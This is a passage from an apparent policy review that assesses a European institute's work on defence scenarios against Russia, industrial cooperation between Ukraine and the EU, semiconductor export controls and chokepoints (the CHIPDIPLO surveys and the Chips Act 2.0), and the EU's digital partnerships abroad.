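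| Scenario | Possible targets | Likelihood | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe-by-battle: a limited operation to test whether NATO and the EU respond together | Svalbard, Estonia | Low | Short |
| Invasion Ltd.: drone and missile strikes, then a ground offensive | Estonia, the Suwałki area on the Polish-Lithuanian border | Higher | Medium |
| All-in: overwhelming force from the start, possibly followed by a long war | The Arctic, the Baltic states, eastern Poland and elsewhere | Lower | Medium to long |

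The scenarios partly answer the objection that Europe is buying technology without saying what it is for. Their likelihoods are one analyst's ranking, without probabilities, but the scenarios have different requirements. Europe would have to meet a short attack on Estonia with weapons already in place, while a long war would test how much its factories could produce. Ditrych concludes that Europe needs strong defences against invasion and more long-range precision weapons. But the technology chapter does not build on the scenarios, so readers cannot tell which digital systems would matter most in each war.

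In the Institute's January 2026 survey, experts ranked a hybrid attack on critical infrastructure as the top risk to the EU. In a commentary on the year's risks, Spatafora and Veronica Anghel wrote that a further reduction in US troops would weaken deterrence even if a sudden withdrawal was unlikely. Cybersecurity and robots that monitor infrastructure, two of the technologies in the 2025 brief, are better suited to defending against a hybrid attack than to fighting a land war in the Baltic states.

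### Joining Ukrainian and European industry

To match Ukraine's speed, Europe can also bring Ukrainian companies into its own defence industry. In *Defence integration booster*, a chapter from July, Ditrych and Scazzieri (2026) write that Ukraine's defence industry has grown exponentially since 2022 but remains short of finance and exposed to Russian attack. They write that Europe can offer it capital, the capacity to produce at scale, key technologies and assured future demand. They particularly favour joint ventures on EU territory, to which both sides would contribute designs or production know-how.

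The same two analysts developed the idea in *Building together*, a brief dated 22 September. In the summary on the Institute's *Defence industry* page, they argue that combining Ukrainian innovation with European capital, technology and demand would help Ukraine resist Russia and strengthen Europe's defences.

National procurement is likely to be the main obstacle. The German Marshall Fund's *Neighbors in Arms* (2026) says new EU schemes treat Ukrainian firms equally, or nearly equally, with European ones. But governments still decide what to buy and which equipment to certify, so they can pass over even eligible Ukrainian companies. Joint ventures may reduce this risk, since a government is more likely to buy from a factory in its own country.

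### Uptake and matching EU measures

Several EU measures resemble the Institute's advice, but the timing mostly counts against the Institute having influenced them. The Institute first published *When stars align* on 3 July, although the current PDF is dated December 2025. On 16 July the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund. The proposal, as quoted by 28DIGITAL, a European innovation organisation, calls for making better use of "civil-defence synergies" and dual-use technologies. Thirteen days is far too short for a brief to have shaped a major budget proposal. Both documents probably drew on a debate that the Draghi report had already started.

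The same month, the Commission and Ukraine launched BraveTech EU, which connects the European Defence Fund with Ukraine's own platform for defence start-ups. Defence Industry Europe's *EU and Ukraine launch BraveTech EU to drive joint defence innovation* reports that each side would contribute up to €50 million. The Commission later proposed another programme, AGILE, to transform the defence industry. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, said in a keynote speech at the NATO-Ukraine Defence Innovators Forum that Ukraine's support for innovation had inspired AGILE.

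The closest match is the defence industrial partnership that the EU and Ukraine signed in July 2026. According to the European Commission, it aims to increase joint production of drones by the end of 2026 and of anti-ballistic missiles by 2028. The September brief came too late to affect the partnership. The chapter on joint ventures appeared in the same month as the signing, when officials must already have settled most of the terms.

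The Institute has access to relevant policymakers. On 10 July 2026 Everts, Scazzieri, Spatafora and Teer presented the Chaillot Paper to Commissioner Kubilius, and the Institute reported "broad convergence" on many of its ideas. The paper could have persuaded him, but he could equally have agreed with it beforehand.

Other uptake has been modest. In November 2025, Finabel (2025), which promotes cooperation between European armies, cited *When stars align* on China's merging of civilian and military research. The Institute also reports that Euractiv's defence newsletter featured the Chaillot Paper, focusing on the call for national forces to operate as one rather than on technology.

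## Semiconductors, cyber diplomacy and digital partnerships

Teer and Spatafora wanted defence budgets to pay for drones and robots, which run on semiconductors. According to the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal to replace the EU's 2023 semiconductor law, the EU produces less than 10% of the world's chips. It depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including those that run AI.

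The Institute works on the problem mainly through the Chips Diplomacy Support Initiative (CHIPDIPLO), which the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne has led since spring 2025. The other partners are research centres in Brussels and Bratislava. CHIPDIPLO (2025) planned five policy papers, seven industry webinars, a risk monitor and several simulations and conferences. Joris Teer leads the Institute's part in the project and has written or co-written three of its papers.

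### Between American and Chinese controls

Modern armed forces need chips. The F-35 fighter, which several European air forces fly, contains chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. AI chips help commanders process information, and better chips give drones sharper sensors and more autonomy. Teer (2025) therefore argued in *Semiconductors* that progress in chips affects the balance of power in Europe and East Asia.

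The United States has tried to keep the best chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. It keeps a list of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology, and its Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with that technology. It has also pressed European governments to restrict what ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced chip-printing machines, can sell to China. China has responded by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, which chipmakers need. In late 2025 it also temporarily blocked exports of chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner.

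European companies that follow American export controls give up sales in China and may face retaliation, while those that ignore them risk fines, prosecution and the loss of American software and parts. The United States can also use its controls against Europe. In 2025, Trump threatened to use them against countries that regulate American digital companies. The threat concerned Nvidia's AI chips, for which Europe has no real substitute.

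### Four sets of rules for 2029

In April 2025 the Institute hosted thirteen lawyers, directors and compliance specialists from ten European chip companies and research organisations. Teer asked them to rate four sets of rules on technology transfer to China that might apply in January 2029, at the end of Trump's second term. Nine completed the final survey, which used scales from 0 to 10.

| Scenario | Likelihood | In the EU's interest | Holds back China's armed forces | Holds back China's industrial dominance |
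|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraterritorial patchwork: the US keeps adding controls on foreign companies by itself | 7.89 | 2.78 | 4.44 | 5.11 |
| Fortress Europe: a new EU body decides on chip exports to China | 3.22 | 6.44 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| CoCom 2.0: the US, most EU states and Asian partners control exports jointly, as the West did against the Soviet Union | 3.44 | 5.55 | 5.00 | 5.11 |
| Grand bargain: the US relaxes its controls and China buys more American goods | 4.89 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 2.78 |

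The participants thought the two outcomes they liked least were the most likely. They preferred predictable rules, even strict ones, to a stream of American decisions they could not influence. But they doubted that Europe would write such rules, because export controls are still mostly national and some capitals have only "a handful" of officials working on them. The American agency responsible for them employs hundreds of specialists.

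Despite its high rating, Fortress Europe also has a weakness, because EU companies could follow American rules even if the EU had its own. In that scenario the Commission encourages companies to ignore American controls, but the participants said companies would keep obeying them because the penalties were too severe.

The averages are given to two decimal places but come from only nine people. If one of them had changed an answer from 2 to 8, the average would have moved by two thirds of a point. The nine also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since most European chip companies regard China as an essential market. That might explain their doubts about whether controls work, but it does not explain why they preferred a strict joint regime to a relaxation. They preferred it because under a grand bargain China would buy American chips ahead of European ones. In autumn 2025 Trump and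 Xi took a step towards that bargain by agreeing to suspend some of their newest controls.

### The 2026 risk survey

A year later the project surveyed a larger group about a wider range of risks. It invited 237 people from its network to rate 20 risks up to late 2031, and 55 replied. Of these, 38 came from the chip industry, research and related bodies, 11 were national or EU policymakers, five worked at think tanks and one was from an EU-funded initiative. Teer (2026) reported the results with Pierre Sel of Institut Montaigne in *The EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey*.

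Each risk received two scores from 0 to 10, one for the threat to Europe's chip supply and one for the threat to the competitiveness of its chip industry. Ten risks scored above 7 on at least one measure.

| Risk | Threat to supply | Threat to competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the Taiwan Strait | 8.20 | 6.05 |
| Export controls on materials | 7.96 | 7.02 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment and technology | 7.47 | 7.31 |
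| High energy and commodity prices in the EU | 7.24 | 7.35 |
| Export controls on chips, especially older types | 7.15 | 4.75 |
| Disruption of sea and air routes | 7.09 | 4.93 |
| Lack of large-scale private capital in the EU | 6.35 | 7.96 |
| Decline of European industries that buy chips | 6.35 | 7.76 |
| Shortage of skilled workers | 6.04 | 7.55 |
| Forced technology transfer | 5.62 | 7.04 |

Teer and Sel rank export controls as the most severe threat to supply, ahead of war, although a Taiwan conflict has the highest single score. The ranking depends on how they grouped the risks. Their war category also includes a conflict between NATO and Russia, which scored only 4.89 for supply, probably because few chips come from the areas near NATO's eastern border. The individual scores are therefore more useful to a policymaker deciding what to prepare for.

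For supply, policymakers rated export controls on materials at 9.00, while industry rated them at 7.33. Chipmakers may be too relaxed about these controls, since they need only small amounts of most of the materials and may forget how much their customers need. On competitiveness, policymakers rated energy prices and the decline of chip-buying industries as more serious than industry did, which suggests that industry was not simply stressing problems that governments could solve with public money.

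The survey's main technical flaw is that respondents were not told to weigh both the likelihood of a risk and the damage it would do. Some may have rated a Taiwan war on its consequences and energy prices on the fact that they are already high, which makes the two scores hard to compare. Teer and Sel acknowledge this, as well as their omission of intellectual property theft. More than three quarters of those invited did not answer, and only two respondents came from companies that use chips in their products. The results are a reasonable guide to what worries European chipmakers, but a much weaker guide to what will happen.

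### Chokepoints as a deterrent

Europe might deter other countries from cutting off its supplies if it could cut off theirs. To do that, it would need to control chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain with so few suppliers that those suppliers can cut others off. CHIPDIPLO's *Autonomy or Indispensability?* (2025), by Teer, Riccardo Bosticco and Antonio Calcara, examines this idea. It contrasts strategic autonomy, which would secure Europe's own supply, with "strategic indispensability", which would make others depend on European technology.

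Fifty people, mostly from industry and research, discussed four scenarios for 2035 at a workshop in June 2025, and 32 of them later rated the scenarios from 1 to 10. The scenario they liked most combined European chokepoints with an alliance that moves other critical production out of China. It scored 7.3 both for being achievable and for being in the EU's interest. Full self-sufficiency scored 1.8 for being achievable. A Europe that relied on chokepoints alone scored 6.6 for being achievable but only 4.6 for desirability, because it would still need others for most of its chips.

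The participants had little faith in deterrence. Even in their preferred scenario, they rated Europe's ability to deter a Chinese export embargo at 4.5 out of 10 and its ability to deter a war over Taiwan at 3.2. Chip executives know how easily their customers could replace them, but they are not experts on how Beijing decides to go to war.

This scepticism has been less visible than the argument itself. The Institute reports that the Financial Times cited the paper for the claim that indispensability could help deter export boycotts "and perhaps even military adventurism by rival states". The Institute presents this claim as a conclusion, but it comes from the introduction, where Teer, Bosticco and Calcara explain the reasoning behind the strategy before they test it.

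Europe's best chokepoint is ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. In the favoured scenario, this monopoly lasts until 2035, and China still cannot build even the previous generation of machines by then. Yet a participant in the workshop on the 2029 rules expected China to make extreme ultraviolet machines within ten years. The scenario also has Europe leading in photonic chips, which use light, and in quantum technology, where it does not yet hold a chokepoint.

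Europe has also used much of this leverage already. The Dutch government licensed ASML in 2018 to export an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer, but let the licence lapse the next year under American pressure. ASML has never shipped such a machine to China, so Europe cannot threaten to stop supplying them. It could still stop selling older machines, spare parts and maintenance. But national governments decide on export licences, so the Netherlands would have to carry out most of the threat and absorb much of the retaliation. Some participants wanted an EU mechanism to make such threats credible. Governments would have to agree in advance when to use it and how to compensate whoever bore the losses.

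A chokepoint is most useful as a threat that Europe rarely carries out, because using it could easily backfire. Participants feared that open threats would provoke China to restrict critical materials, and China could probably hurt Europe faster than Europe could hurt China. Chinese factories can keep running machines they already own, at least for a while, but a European manufacturer that runs out of a rare-earth component has to stop. A long embargo would also give Chinese toolmakers a captive market and deprive ASML of income it needs for research.

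The broader preference for indispensability has plenty of support. Mathieu Duchâtel of Institut Montaigne, who directs CHIPDIPLO, made a similar case in a paper for GLOBSEC US Foundation, so the project was partly testing its own director's idea. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) also recommends indispensability over self-sufficiency. The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to use its irreplaceable products to create mutual dependence, so that partners and rivals have an interest in keeping it supplied. This aim is more modest than deterring a war and easier to reconcile with the workshop's scores.

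### From the project to the Chips Act

The project has had direct access to the people who write and negotiate EU chip policy. According to Institut Montaigne's *Rehearsing the EU's Response to Semiconductor Supply Disruptions* (2025), the consortium and the Commission ran a simulation in November 2025 in which officials from all 27 member states practised using the first Chips Act's crisis tools to respond to a chip shortage. On 19 February 2026 the Institute presented the project to the Council's working party on telecommunications. The Council of the European Union's *Chips Diplomacy Support Initiative* (2026), a note that circulated the slides to national delegations, describes the Institute as an "external stakeholder" whose views are not the Council's.

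The Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June. In the proposal, the Commission promises a plan by mid-2027 for managing chip crises, which will build on its first simulation of supply disruptions, held with member states in 2025. The passage on the simulation in the proposal's opening memorandum does not name CHIPDIPLO, but the date, subject and participants match. This is good evidence that the project affected how the EU prepares for a shortage. It is weaker evidence of the Institute's own influence, because the Institute was one of four partners and the public account does not identify who designed the exercise.

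The evidence of influence on the policy's aims is weaker. The Commission wants to increase the EU's "indispensability" in chips and puts more emphasis on creating demand for European products, both of which the December paper favoured. But all 27 governments had already called for European "control points" in a September 2025 declaration, and the Commission says its proposal helps to implement that declaration. The Commission also wants a leading-edge factory that could begin pilot production of AI and other chips between 2030 and 2033. This leans further towards self-sufficiency than most of the workshop's participants did.

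The project held a second simulation on 8 July 2026, with about 40 people from industry. CHIPDIPLO (2026) reports that a Commission official, Pierre Chastanet, closed the public conference the next day. By then the proposal was five weeks old, so these events could affect only the negotiations over it and how the EU carries it out.

The Commission has access to the project partly because it funds it. The Institute states that DG CONNECT, the Commission department that handles digital policy and chips, pays 90% of the cost. Regular briefings to the Commission were among the project's planned outputs, so they do not show that officials valued the advice. Teer and Sel report that Commission officials and an industry group said the survey's approach had changed how they thought about risk. This is encouraging, but it is the project's own account of feedback that came partly from its funder.

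The Institute's core budget comes from member states, so losing the project would not threaten its survival. The papers carry the usual disclaimers and contain real criticism. Teer, Bosticco and Calcara cite the EU's auditors on the first Chips Act's unrealistic target of 20% of world production, and write that Europe and its partners are "not even remotely on track" to move critical supplies out of China. Yet these criticisms mostly support a stronger chip policy, which DG CONNECT also wants. The project covers which partners and policies Europe should choose, but not whether the EU should spend less on chips and more on something else. A department that runs the policy has little reason to fund research on that question.

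### Digital partnerships and cyber diplomacy

The chip workshops concluded that Europe needs allies because it cannot make everything itself. In *Autonomy through partnerships*, Bômont and von der Brelie (2026) apply the same reasoning to digital policy as a whole. They argue that the EU has concentrated on its internal market and now needs a clearer strategy abroad to diversify its suppliers and win support for its rules.

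To see what the EU already does, they collected 199 digital initiatives that it leads, funds or coordinates, covering activities up to May 2026. They sorted them by region and into five fields: regulation, research and skills, infrastructure, cybersecurity, and defence. An initiative can count in several regions or fields. The EU's northern and eastern neighbours have the most initiatives. Central Asia has the fewest, slightly fewer than the Arctic.

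Their main finding is that the EU now does much more than export regulations, but that its efforts are fragmented. In Latin America, for example, it has many projects on rules and skills but invests far less in infrastructure than China or the United States. In the Arctic, member states have taken separate approaches to undersea cables because the EU has no common digital policy there.

The project count alone cannot establish fragmentation, because it gives a diplomatic dialogue the same weight as an undersea cable and does not measure spending, overlap or results. Bômont and von der Brelie partly recognise this when they warn that the modest number of projects in Northeast Asia understates their importance. The EU works there with Japan and South Korea on chips, AI and next-generation (6G) mobile networks. The case for fragmentation therefore rests mainly on their regional descriptions,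 which are persuasive for the Arctic but weaker elsewhere.

The mapping also shows that the EU has kept up cyber diplomacy with several partners. It has a regular cyber dialogue with Ukraine and has authorised Moldova to use its Cybersecurity Reserve, which provides help after serious attacks. It also works with its eastern neighbours against disinformation. In the Middle East and North Africa, it concentrates on cybercrime and responses to attacks, partly because tight state control of information makes broader cooperation difficult. The formal cyber dialogue with the United States has stalled since Trump returned to office, but EU and US cybersecurity agencies still share information, which suggests that technical cooperation survives political disputes better than high-level meetings do.

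Chinese telecoms companies are the EU's main competitors in many of these regions. They supply most of the basic networks in Southeast Asia and the Pacific, as well as much of Africa's mobile equipment, and Huawei has a large role in Central Asia's 5G and fibre networks. The EU encourages its neighbours to adopt its 5G security standards and helps pay for cables and satellites elsewhere. Bômont and von der Brelie accept that the EU cannot match China's financing in Africa. They suggest that it combine connections, training and help with regulation in a single offer. That may appeal to governments that want more than one supplier, but authoritarian governments often prefer equipment with fewer conditions attached.

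A more basic objection is that digital sovereignty is a false promise. Data constantly crosses borders, and much of Europe's data is stored on foreign-owned servers, so no European law can give the EU full control over it. Bômont and von der Brelie would agree that isolation is impossible. For them, autonomy means room to manoeuvre, which the EU can gain by spreading its dependence across trusted partners.

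This is weaker than full strategic autonomy but more realistic. It is most effective where the EU has several partners to choose from, as it does for undersea cables, research and some chipmaking materials. It is far less effective for cloud services, because no other partner can replace American suppliers on the same scale.
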